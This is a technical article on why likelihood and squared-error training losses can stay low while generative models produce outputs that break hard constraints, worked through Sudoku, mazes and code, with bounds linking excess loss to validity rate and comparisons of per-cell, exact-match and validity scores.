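# Why likelihood training gives low loss to outputs that break hard constraints

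## Likelihood losses, hard constraints and near misses

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new outputs of the same kind, such as text, images, computer code or plans. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the examples. For most models, the loss is a sum or average over small pieces, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image. But many outputs are useful only as a whole. A program with one undeclared variable does not compile, and a route that crosses one wall does not solve a maze. So a model can reach a low loss and still produce outputs that are almost right but useless.

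A hard constraint is a rule that an output either fully satisfies or breaks. For a given input $x$, the valid set $C$ consists of the outputs that satisfy every hard constraint. A generator is a trained model together with the procedure that draws finished outputs from it. A near miss is an output that breaks at least one hard constraint but differs only slightly from some output in $C$.

### The valid set of a Sudoku board

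Sudoku is a common test case because its rules are short and only a tiny fraction of possible grids are valid. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, describe the board as 81 cells under 27 overlapping units: nine rows, nine columns and nine 3×3 boxes. Each unit must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and every cell belongs to three units. A puzzle fills in some cells as clues. According to *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (2026), about 6.67×10²¹ complete grids obey the rules. There are roughly 2×10⁷⁷ ways to fill 81 cells with these digits, so a random grid has about a 3 in 10⁵⁶ chance of being valid.

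Two valid boards also never differ in just one cell. Changing a cell of a valid board from 1 to 2, for example, removes the only 1 from its row, column and box, so all three become invalid. Drozdova (2026), in *Can Continuous-Time Diffusion Models Generate and Solve Globally Constrained Discrete Problems?*, calls "almost correct" samples meaningless here for this reason.

One can still measure how close an invalid output is to being valid. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds up the share of digits missing from each row, column and box, so a valid board scores zero. Changing one cell of a valid 9×9 board would leave one digit missing from each of three units, for a score of 3 × 1/9, or one third. Another measure is the number of changes needed to repair the output. *Internal Guidance* shows an invalid grid that is eight bit flips from the nearest valid grid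 in a binary encoding, and the repair changes some parts that broke no rule.

A verifier is a program that checks whether an output lies in $C$. A Sudoku verifier takes a few lines of code. The one in *Grab a Coffee* (2026) checks the output's format, the clues, and the row, column and box rules, and it needs no method for solving the puzzle. For mathematical formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, the compiler can serve as the verifier, as Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) point out in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*.

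Other domains need more complex verifiers, which can themselves be wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a language model write its answer to a physics problem as a Python function. They run the function on a few inputs, typically five, and check that the results match a reference solution to within 10⁻⁶. In one case the reference code covered only some of the inputs, so the verifier rejected correct answers. Sudoku is appealing partly because its verifier has no such gap.

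### The loss on tokens

A language model writes its output as a sequence of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary such as word fragments or, for Sudoku, digits. At each position it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The standard training loss, token cross-entropy, takes the probability that the model gave to the token in the training example and adds up the negative logarithms:

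$$L_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability, $x$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of one training example. The sum runs over these tokens (81 for a board written cell by cell), and training averages it over the data set. Since the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the sum equals $-\log q(y \mid x)$, the negative log-probability of the whole board, which is why it is also called a likelihood loss.

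The formula conditions each prediction on the earlier tokens of the *training example*, which are correct, rather than on tokens the model produced. This is teacher forcing, a method that *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to Williams and Zipser (1989). Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to the right digit at cell 40 and 0.1 to a wrong one. The loss at that cell is $-\log 0.9$, and the model receives the right digit before it predicts cell 41. When the same model generates a board by itself, it puts the wrong digit in cell 40 one time in ten and then has to fill the remaining 41 cells around it.

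*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way never learns to recover from failure. That seems too strong as a general claim. Kniazev and Fijalkow also train with the correct preceding tokens, but their examples show recoveries because they record a solver's steps, including guesses that led to a contradiction and special tokens for undoing them. The conclusion fits data in which every step is right, such as a list of finished boards.

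### The squared error of diffusion and flow models

Most image and video generators instead use diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and turn it into an output over many small steps, changing all parts of the output together. Drozdova applies this method to Sudoku by giving each cell nine numbers, one per digit, so a board is a table of 729 numbers. At the end, the program picks the digit with the largest number in each cell.

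To train a flow model, one takes a real example $x_1$, a draw of random noise $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and blends them into $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend and has to predict the direction from the noise to the example. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Flow Matching*, give the loss as

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_1}\left[\, \lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

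The expectation averages over times, noise draws and training examples, and the squared norm adds up the squared errors of all pixels or, for Sudoku, of all 729 numbers. We call this type of loss a pixel loss, even when the numbers are not pixels. Diffusion models often predict the noise or the clean example instead of the direction. Gagneux and colleagues show that these versions differ in how heavily they weight each noise level but have the same ideal solution.

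That ideal solution is an average. If a noisy table is equally compatible with two valid boards, the prediction with the lowest squared error points to the midpoint between them, where a cell may be half 1 and half 4. The method can still produce valid boards, because the average only sets the direction of one small step. With exact predictions and small enough steps, the finished samples would follow the distribution of the data. Invalid boards can appear when the network's predictions are inexact or the steps are too large.

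Model type does not strictly determine the loss, either. In *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models*, Bai, Izermine and colleagues (2026) train a flow model on Sudoku with cross-entropy, which scores the model's prediction of the clean digit in every position.

### What a low loss measures

Even a perfect model of varied data has a token loss above zero, because it can't predict which of several legitimate continuations an example will contain. *Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim, 2026) gives an example in which the same beginning of a program is followed in the training data by the variable x four times and by y once, and both are allowed. The best prediction assigns probabilities of 0.8 to x and 0.2 to y, for an average loss of 0.50 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). A model that assigns 0.5 to each has a loss of 0.69 nats. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the excess loss.

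For cross-entropy the excess loss equals a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from the data to the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence measures how much less probable the model makes an output than it really is, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over outputs drawn from the true distribution $p$. It is zero only if the model matches $p$ exactly. It includes every mismatch, whether or not a rule is broken. In Kim's example, the excess of 0.19 nats involves no violation, because both variables are legal.

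The likelihood loss is an average over examples drawn from the data. If the data contain only valid outputs, no invalid output contributes a term to that average. Assigning probability to invalid outputs then raises the loss only because it leaves less probability for the valid ones.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that likelihood training is "blind" to constraints may mean two things. The first is that the loss on a single prediction changes little when one element is wrong. If a model is nearly certain of the correct digit in 80 cells of a Sudoku board and badly wrong about the last, 80 of the 81 loss terms are close to zero and the average stays low, although the resulting board is useless. The same holds for squared error, where one bad cell affects only a few of 729 numbers.

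The other claim is that the model's distribution may give much of its total probability to invalid outputs even though the loss on valid training examples is low. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) repeats an extreme case from van den Oord and Dambre, in which a very good model is mixed with white noise so that 99% of all samples are noise. The mixture still gives every real example at least 1% of the probability that the good model gives it, so the log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats, however large the output is. Real models of 32×32 images can differ by thousands of nats, so the mixture still has an excellent log-likelihood even though nearly everything it generates is useless.

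Neither claim implies the other. The noise argument uses only the probability of complete outputs, so it also applies to models without tokens. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise trace errors to fitting a distribution, not to word-by-word prediction. Conversely, a model whose loss is a sum over cells would never produce an invalid board if it matched an error-free data distribution exactly. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, prove a version of this for finite data, provided that the model family being trained contains the true distribution.

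Where that condition fails, the model must trade off fitting real data against producing only valid outputs. Hanneke and colleagues distinguish *coverage*, how well the model predicts real data, from *validity*, the probability that a sample from the model is valid. They consider simple models of LaTeX formulas that choose each character based on the previous few. One such model could avoid mismatched braces by closing every brace quickly and never nesting them. All its formulas would compile, but it would fit real formulas worse than a less restricted model that sometimes leaves a brace open, so maximum likelihood training would select the less restricted model.

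Neither loss corrects for this, because ordinary supervised training never scores the model's own finished outputs. Cross-entropy starts from a correct sequence and pixel loss from a correct example with noise added, and in both cases the model never generates a complete output for a verifier to check. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise write that, for video models trained on recordings of solved mazes and puzzles, imitation "does not directly optimize the correctness of sampled outputs".

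### Three scores for a finished board

Evaluation has to look at the finished outputs instead, and three scores are in common use. The validity rate is the share of the model's own samples that satisfy every hard constraint. Per-element accuracy is the share of tokens, cells or steps that agree with a reference output. Exact match asks whether the whole output equals that reference. Take this valid board as the reference:

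```
1 2 3 | 4 5 6 | 7 8 9
4 5 6 | 7 8 9 | 1 2 3
7 8 9 | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6
------+-------+------
2 3 1 | 5 6 4 | 8 9 7
5 6 4 | 8 9 7 | 2 3 1
8 9 7 | 2 3 1 | 5 6 4
------+-------+------
3 1 2 | 6 4 5 | 9 7 8
6 4 5 | 9 7 8 | 3 1 2
9 7 8 | 3 1 2 | 6 4 5
```

Suppose the puzzle leaves six cells blank: the top two cells of the first, fourth and seventh columns. In the reference solution, they hold 1, 4, 7 in the first row and 4, 7, 1 in the second. Swapping the two rows' digits in these columns still leaves each digit once in every row, column and box, so the puzzle has two valid solutions. We can compare a model that finds the other solution with one that copies the reference but writes a 2 in the top left corner.

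| Output | Cells that agree with the reference | Exact match | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference board | 81 of 81 (100%) | yes | yes |
| The other solution | 75 of 81 (92.6%) | no | yes |
| The reference with one wrong cell | 80 of 81 (98.8%) | no | no |

Per-element accuracy is higher for the invalid board than for the valid one. The gap is wider over the six blanks alone, where the invalid board matches the reference solution in five cells and the valid board in none. Exact match rejects both boards because neither matches the reference in every cell.

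A model can produce valid solutions much more often than it matches the reference. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested small networks on puzzles with more blanks than those in training. Their main model gave a valid solution to 34% of the puzzles in the first harder tier but matched the reference on 6.2%. The share of puzzles with a single solution fell from 100% in the easiest tier to zero in the hardest. The researchers avoid per-cell scores, which they say saturate "misleadingly".

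Per-element accuracy also does not determine the share of correct boards. Kniazev and Fijalkow report 98.4% of cells and 97.5% of boards correct. If errors fell on cells independently, 98.4% accuracy per cell would leave only about 27% of boards without a mistake. The errors must instead be concentrated in the few incorrect boards, which on average have well over half of their cells wrong and so are hardly near misses.

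The validity rate depends on the sampling procedure as well as the model. Drozdova sampled from one trained network in several ways, and the share of valid samples ranged from 0.03% to 13%, with the same training loss throughout.

Three kinds of methods address invalid outputs. Enforcement during generation blocks or repairs choices that would break a rule, without changing the model. For example, constrained decoding forbids the tokens that a rule checker rejects at each step. A constraint penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the violation, such as the number of missing digits. With a terminal reward, the model generates complete outputs, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

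## Calculating what a violation costs in the loss

The probability that a model gives to invalid outputs raises its likelihood loss by an amount we can calculate exactly. In a long output, this increase is spread over many tokens, so a model that breaks a rule half the time can have almost the same loss per token as one that never does.

### Splitting the excess loss

Suppose that every output in the data is valid. Let $p$ be the distribution of the data, $q$ the distribution of the model's samples, and $Z$ the validity rate, which is the total probability that $q$ gives to the valid set $C$. If one draws outputs from the model and throws away the invalid ones, the rest follow the restricted distribution

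$$q_C(y) = \frac{q(y)}{Z} \quad \text{for } y \in C,$$

and all other outputs have probability zero. Since every output in the data lies in $C$, each of them satisfies $q(y) = Z\,q_C(y)$, and therefore

$$\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \log \frac{p(y)}{q_C(y)} - \log Z.$$

Averaging over the data turns the two fractions into KL divergences and leaves the constant $\log Z$ as it is:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_C) - \log Z.$$

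The left side is the excess loss of a whole output. The first term on the right measures how badly the model divides its probability among the valid outputs, and $-\log Z$ is the cost of the invalid ones. A KL divergence is never negative, so $-\log Z$ cannot exceed the excess loss, which gives a lower bound on the validity rate:

$$Z \ge e^{-\text{excess loss}}.$$

For example, suppose a puzzle has two solutions that are equally common in the data. A model assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and assigns the remaining 0.5 to invalid boards. Its excess loss is 0.71 nats, of which 0.69 come from the invalid boards and 0.02 from the uneven split between the two solutions.

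*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves this identity and uses it to calculate how many attempts rejection sampling needs. Rejection sampling draws outputs until one passes the verifier, which takes $1/Z$ attempts on average. *Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim) shows that the same split holds for a single token.

When there are many inputs, such as a set of puzzles, each has its own validity rate. The bound still holds for the averages, but it can be loose. Suppose a model always solves nine of ten puzzles but gives valid solutions to the tenth a total probability of only 0.1%. Its average validity rate is 90%, but its average excess loss is at least 0.69 nats, so the bound guarantees an average validity rate of only 50%.

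Rittler and Chaudhuri start from Pinsker's inequality, which is more familiar than the identity but gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the share of invalid samples to the square root of half the excess loss. To guarantee 99% validity this way, the excess loss has to be below 0.0002 nats, whereas 0.01 nats is enough by the identity.

### The cost per token

The table gives the smallest excess loss, in nats, that is compatible with each validity rate.

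| Validity rate | Whole output | Per cell (81 cells) | Per token (2,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.00012 | 0.000005 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.0013 | 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0086 | 0.00035 |
| 10% | 2.303 | 0.028 | 0.0012 |
| 1% | 4.605 | 0.057 | 0.0023 |

Training software usually reports the average loss per token. For programs of 2,000 tokens, a log with three decimals could show the same loss for a model whose programs all compile and for one whose programs fail to compile half the time.

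Complete Sudoku boards show how little a low validity rate can add to the total loss. If all 6.67×10²¹ valid boards are equally common in the data, the best possible loss is the logarithm of that number, which is 50.3 nats per board, or 0.62 per cell. A model that gives every digit a probability of 1/9 in every cell has a loss of 178.0 nats, which is 127.7 above the best possible. After training removes 96% of this excess, leaving 4.6 nats, it may still be that only 1% of the boards the model generates are valid.

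Removing the last few violations lowers the loss the least. Going from 99% to 100% validity saves 0.01 nats per output, and ordinary training can't reach 100% anyway. Kim and colleagues give the example of a rule against the word "bad". A language model fine-tuned on text without the word would still give it some probability, because the softmax, the function that turns the network's scores into probabilities, never outputs an exact zero. They also expect that making the word much rarer would take a huge data set, because the examples only show its absence.

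The identity also quantifies the trade-off between validity and fit that arises when a model family does not contain the true distribution. Halving the validity rate adds 0.69 nats to the loss, so the total loss still falls if the fit among valid outputs improves by more than that. Hanneke and colleagues give an extreme example in which the data are uniform over an irregular valid region of the plane, and each model is uniform over some rectangle. A small rectangle inside the valid region would produce only valid samples, but any rectangle that misses a data point has infinite loss. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, even if most of its area is invalid.

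### The mixture argument of 2015

Researchers knew of the problem long before language models wrote programs. *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, by Lucas Theis, Aäron van den Oord and Matthias Bethge, contains the mixture mentioned earlier, of 1% good model and 99% noise. If the good model matches the data and the noise is practically never valid, the identity applies with $Z = 0.01$. The first term vanishes and the second is $\log 100$, so the mixture's loss is 4.6 nats per example higher than the good model's.

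A Sudoku version shows where in the sequence the extra loss occurs. The model has a 1% chance of writing a valid board, chosen uniformly from all valid boards, and a 99% chance of filling every cell with a random digit. To calculate the loss, one feeds the model a valid board from the data. The board's first row, which has nine different digits, is about 1,068 times as probable under the valid-board component as under the random-digit component. After that row, the valid-board component has a weight of 92%, so the model's predictions come almost entirely from it. The first nine cells account for 4.5 of the 4.6 nats of extra loss, and the other 72 account for only 0.09.

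When the same model generates a board by itself, it usually begins with a random row. That row almost always repeats a digit, which rules out the good component, so the rest of the board is random too. As a result, 99% of the model's boards are useless, even though it looks nearly perfect from the second row on under teacher forcing. The 2015 paper notes that, for images, such a mixture can still fill in missing pixels well, because the visible part of a real image makes the good component far more probable.

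### From accuracy per cell to whole boards

Accuracy per cell is easier to read than a loss, and people often convert it into a share of correct boards. Suppose a model gets 99% of cells right on puzzles with a single solution. If errors are independent, the chance that all 81 cells are right is

$$0.99^{81} \approx 0.44,$$

so more than half of the boards are invalid. With 2,000 tokens, any of which can ruin the output, the same accuracy leaves about two correct outputs in a billion. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the general formula, $(1-e)^n$ for an error rate $e$ and $n$ tokens, to a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun about models that write one token at a time. It is accurate only if the errors really are independent.

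Independence means that a mistake in one cell does not change the chance of a mistake in another, and that no puzzle is harder than another. Without this assumption, 99% accuracy per cell is compatible with anywhere from 19% to about 99% of boards being correct. The share is 19% if every faulty board has exactly one wrong cell, because 81 cells with a 1% error rate then make 81% of boards faulty. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of bound for models that copy strings of bits. The share is about 99% if all the errors fall on a few boards that are wrong almost everywhere.

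The errors of trained Sudoku models have been far from independent. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to fill in the blanks from top left to bottom right. It got 58.64% of the blanks right and solved 7.2% of the puzzles completely. If its errors were independent, it would solve only about two puzzles in 100,000, even with just 20 blanks per puzzle. Its errors therefore cluster, as do those of Kniazev and Fijalkow's model.

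One cause may be that mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the earlier turns of a long task and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell further as more errors were inserted, and larger models did no better. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect. Such cascades lower average accuracy, but they do not make flawless outputs rarer, because they begin only after an output has already failed. For a given average accuracy, more outputs are therefore flawless than the formula predicts.

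Calculating from the model's probabilities instead of its accuracy avoids the assumption that its errors are independent. The probabilities of successive digits multiply, so a model that gives 0.99 to the right digit at all 81 steps produces the right board with probability 0.44. Its total loss is 0.81 nats, and $e^{-0.81}$ is also 0.44. The bound holds with equality here because the puzzle has only one valid board.

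### Why the bound is hard to use

The bound requires the excess loss, but the loss measured during training is the total loss. The difference between them is the entropy of the data, which is the loss even a perfect model would have. Calculating the entropy requires the true probability of each output, which is usually unknown, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle*.

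One can use the total loss in the bound instead of the excess, since for tokens the total is never smaller, but the resulting bound may be too weak to be useful. For example, a perfect model of random Sudoku boards has a total loss of 50.3 nats, so the bound guarantees a validity rate of only 1.5×10⁻²², although the actual rate is 100%.

In some cases the entropy is known. If every puzzle has one solution and the model writes it in a fixed order, the entropy is zero and the whole loss is excess. Even if each puzzle has one solution, a varying order keeps the entropy above zero. Kniazev and Fijalkow's puzzles have unique solutions, but the solver that produced the training data places digits in a partly random order, so even a perfect model could not predict every step. Chen and colleagues name another case, in which a model learns from a teacher network whose probabilities are available.

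For a given excess loss per token, the guaranteed validity rate is lower for longer outputs. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens, which guarantees a validity rate of only two in a billion. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph problem with outputs of different lengths, the excess loss per output at the end of training grew in proportion to the length.

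The loss also has to be measured on new data. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) construct a case where each question has three possible answers. The first two are correct and equally common in the data. One model gives the answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so it is never wrong. The other models give 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one. They differ in which correct answer they favour on each question.

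If each question occurs only once in the training set, one of these other models happens to favour the answers that the set contains. Its training loss is $-\log(5/8)$, or 0.47 nats, against 0.69 for the model that is never wrong, so training selects it even though a quarter of its answers are wrong. On new answers to the same questions, its loss would be 1.27 nats, which is 0.58 more than that of the model that is never wrong. About half of this excess comes from the probability it gives to wrong answers, and the rest from splitting probability unevenly between the correct ones.

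Rittler and Chaudhuri point out that testing on new data can also mislead, because a model can have an enormous loss on outputs so rare that the test set will probably contain none of them. The measured average loss then looks fine, although the true excess loss may be unlimited.

### Valid outputs with a high loss

A low excess loss guarantees a high validity rate, but the reverse is not true. A model that always writes the same valid Sudoku board never breaks a rule, but its loss on varied data is infinite because it gives every other board a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues mention two language models of this kind, one that always answers "I don't know" and one that recites random training texts. Neither makes errors if the training texts contain none, but both are very poor models of language. The first term of the identity accounts for all of their excess loss.

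If we replace the noise in the mixture with one memorised valid board, the model writes that board 99% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from all valid boards. The excess loss is again about 4.6 nats, but now every sample is valid. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* uses the same construction with memorised training images. A model with an excess loss of about 4.6 nats can therefore have any validity rate from 1% to 100%.

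### When the reference is one of many solutions

Comparing a board with the reference is most misleading when a puzzle has several solutions and the data set stores only one. In the earlier example with two solutions, a board with one wrong cell agreed with the reference in more cells than the other valid solution did. Valid solutions can differ far more than those two do. Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) report in *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* that a Sudoku with 16 clues can have 10,000 solutions, some of which differ in 61 cells. Daimi (2026) notes in *Proximal Targets* that two solutions of the same Sudoku always differ in at least four cells, so a board with one, two or three wrong cells is always invalid and always closer to the reference than any other solution.

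The training loss can have the same fault. Suppose two networks each predict all 81 cells at once. In every cell, they give one digit a probability of 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other eight. The first network's favoured digits form a valid board that differs from the reference in 40 cells. The second network's favoured digits match the reference except for one wrong digit.

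| Favoured board | Loss against the reference | Validity rate of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, 40 cells from the reference | 268 nats | at least 44% |
| Invalid, 1 cell from the reference | 7.5 nats | about 0.06% |

A model that writes one token at a time is affected less, because it predicts each token from the reference digits before it. Once the reference has departed from the model's most probable solution, those digits show which solution to follow. An ideal token model of 10,000 equally common solutions has a loss of only 9.2 nats, all of it entropy.

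A network that fills in each cell separately cannot coordinate them. In Daimi's smallest example, two cells must contain either 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. If the network cannot predict which order the stored answer uses, it gets the lowest loss by giving each digit a 50% probability in each cell. Sampling the cells separately then produces an invalid answer, 1 and 1 or 2 and 2, half the time. The loss is 1.39 nats, compared with 0.69 for a perfect model, and the difference of 0.69 nats is exactly what a 50% validity rate adds to the loss.

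The effect on real puzzles is severe. Daimi trained a small network that revises a draft board eight times, with one stored solution as the target for every revision. It solved 96% of puzzles with a single solution but only 2.5% of those with 2 to 64 solutions. A network four times as large solved 2.4% of the puzzles with several solutions. On one puzzle with nine solutions, all eight random starting drafts ended in the same grid, which mixed several solutions and had nine cells that broke a rule. When Daimi changed only the target, to the solution nearest to the current draft, the network solved 98.8% of the puzzles with several solutions. An older method from Nandwani and colleagues, which scores each prediction against the nearest known solution, solved 98.3% in the same test. That method needs a list of solutions for each training puzzle. Daimi's method can use a solver instead of a list,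 and it solved 97.0% that way.

Mazes raise the same problem because they often have several shortest paths. The Maze-Hard benchmark provides one reference path for each training maze, and *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) warns that some outputs that differ from it are valid alternatives. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) instead samples several shortest paths for each maze in advance, and counts a step as correct if it lies on at least one sampled path that agrees with the choices made so far.

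## Judging whether a lower loss will mean fewer violations

Someone choosing between two models, or between checkpoints (copies saved during one training run), rarely knows the excess loss of either. They have only the two losses on the same validation data and want to know whether the model with the lower loss will also break fewer rules. It often will, but in several known cases a lower loss comes with more violations.

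### Predicting each element separately

In the earlier example of two cells that hold either 1 and 2 or 2 and 1, a network that predicts the cells separately produces a valid answer half the time at its lowest loss, 1.39 nats. Suppose the network puts a 1 in the first cell with probability 0.9 and in the second with probability 0.1. It then produces a valid answer 82% of the time, nearly always the same one. But its loss rises to 2.41 nats, because half of the training examples have the other valid answer, which it almost never produces. Training it to the lowest loss would reduce the validity rate to 50%.

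The same conflict arises when a model has to commit to one answer. The Hamming loss is the share of elements that are wrong. The subset 0/1 loss is 1 if the output contains any error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of outputs with at least one error. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) gives the best prediction for each loss. Picking the most likely value of each element separately minimises the expected Hamming loss, while picking the most likely output as a whole minimises the expected subset 0/1 loss.

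If exactly two of three switches must be on and the three valid settings are equally common, each switch is on two thirds of the time. The prediction with the lowest expected Hamming loss is therefore that all three are on, which is never valid. This prediction always gets two thirds of the switches right, while predicting a valid setting gets five ninths right on average.

Combining several models can produce the same fault. If three models each predict a different valid setting, a majority vote on each switch again turns all three on. Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020), in *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers*, warn against voting this way when the whole output has to be right. In their example, the most likely answer is (0,0,0), with probability 1/4, but a vote on each element tends to give (1,1,1), which has probability 3/16.

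A language model's token loss is also a sum over elements, but each term depends on the tokens before it, so the model can coordinate the elements. For this reason, Waegeman and colleagues treat the log-loss of models that predict labels in a chain as a stand-in for subset 0/1 loss. In the two-cell example, a token model can write either digit first and then the other, so it reaches the best possible loss, 0.69 nats, and its output is always valid. A perfect token model also stays valid under greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, because every token it picks continues some valid output. The result may not be the most likely output overall.

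### Filling in many tokens at once

Masked diffusion language models fall between these two cases. They start with every position hidden, predict all hidden positions at each step, and fix some of them. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) explains that the model samples the tokens it fixes in one step independently of each other and cannot change them later. In the two-cell example, the same trained network, with the same training loss, produces valid output half the time if it fills both cells in one step and every time if it fills them one at a time.

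Suppose an output of 1,000 tokens consists of 500 such pairs, and the sampler assigns each token at random to one of 64 steps. The two tokens of a pair land in the same step one time in 64 and then clash half the time. Each pair therefore has only a 1 in 128 chance of clashing, but just 2% of outputs have no clashes. The excess loss of the sampled outputs is 3.9 nats, or 0.004 per token. With 1,000 steps, 78% of outputs have no clashes. For longer outputs, 64 steps would keep the excess per token at 0.004, but the number of steps would have to grow with the length to keep the same percentage of outputs free of clashes.

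In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) prove results about both loss and validity for more general languages. If each token depends only on the few before it, the number of sampling steps needed for nearly optimal perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) does not grow with the length of the output. They also construct a language of 16 symbols in which, at a certain fixed ratio of steps to length, more than half of the outputs are invalid, however long they are. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) bounds the sampling error by a quantity that is inversely proportional to the number of steps and grows with how much the tokens depend on each other.

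Feng and colleagues trained networks on artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens. The networks reached the best possible perplexity on the data, so the validation loss showed no sign of a problem. They needed only about 64 steps to generate text with a perplexity similar to that of a token-by-token model. As the number of steps increased, the share of invalid sequences fell much more slowly than perplexity and was still above zero at 2,048 steps, whereas token-by-token models produced no invalid sequences. On school mathematics problems, a larger model's answers were about 30 tokens long, and its accuracy fell sharply when it used fewer than about 30 steps.

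*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* avoids clashes by fixing one token per step. Even then, the network benefits from processing the hidden cells together. Blocking the exchange of information between hidden positions inside the network lowered Sudoku accuracy from 80.2% to 68.1%.

### A wrong copy with almost no average loss

A model that writes one token at a time can have an average loss close to zero on a long output that it gets wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a copying task. The model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to write the same string again, so each input has exactly one valid output.

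The proof assumes a decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture of language models, in which each position uses information only from earlier ones. It also assumes that the position embeddings, the numbers that mark each token's place, satisfy a technical condition that most embeddings in use meet. The model decodes greedily, and its probabilities stay above a positive minimum so that every term of the loss is finite.

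Suppose such a model correctly copies the first $N$ bits of some infinite string, for every $N$, and always gives the right bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. Then for every sufficiently large $N$ there is another string of length $N$ that the model miscopies, although its average loss on that string is less than

$$-\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ can be any positive number. If the model copies the first string with complete certainty, the average loss on the miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

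The second string is the first with a single bit flipped. A 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that the predictions of such a transformer barely change when a small enough share of its input changes. One bit in a very long string is a small enough share, so the model writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. If it gives the right bit a probability of one in a million, the loss on that bit is 13.8 nats, which adds 0.0014 nats per bit to the average loss over 10,000 bits.

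The effect depends on the averaging. Greedy decoding picks the wrong bit only if the right bit has a probability of at most one half, so the total loss on a miscopied string is at least 0.69 nats at any length. The error is therefore still visible in the total loss of each output.

Veličković and colleagues also argue in a corollary that as the loss on the first string approaches zero, the gradient of the average loss on the miscopied string vanishes. They conclude that a model cannot learn both strings. The published proof assumes that the prediction error goes to zero at every position, which is impossible at the flipped bit. The gradient of the average still vanishes, because the flipped bit contributes only one bounded term, which is divided by $N$. But the gradient of the summed loss need not vanish, so the conclusion that a model cannot learn both strings seems too strong.

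The tests used a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. The models were a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, which was only prompted. As the strings grew longer, the predictions for the two became more alike. The probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed, while that string's average loss approached the first's. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

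The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not how common they are, so it does not limit the validity rate over a data set. It also implies little about short strings. If the model samples at random instead of decoding greedily, the argument holds only when the expected number of random errors in the whole string is far below one. A less confident model often miscopies even the first string.

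### Confidence and accuracy

A lower loss can also go with lower accuracy when there is only one prediction to make and nothing to average over. Veličković and colleagues consider a yes-or-no task in which a model with accuracy $a$ always gives its preferred answer the probability $1-\gamma$. Its average loss is

$$-a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma.$$

This table applies the formula to three models.

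| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) | Correct when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.55 | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 68% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.69 | 90% |

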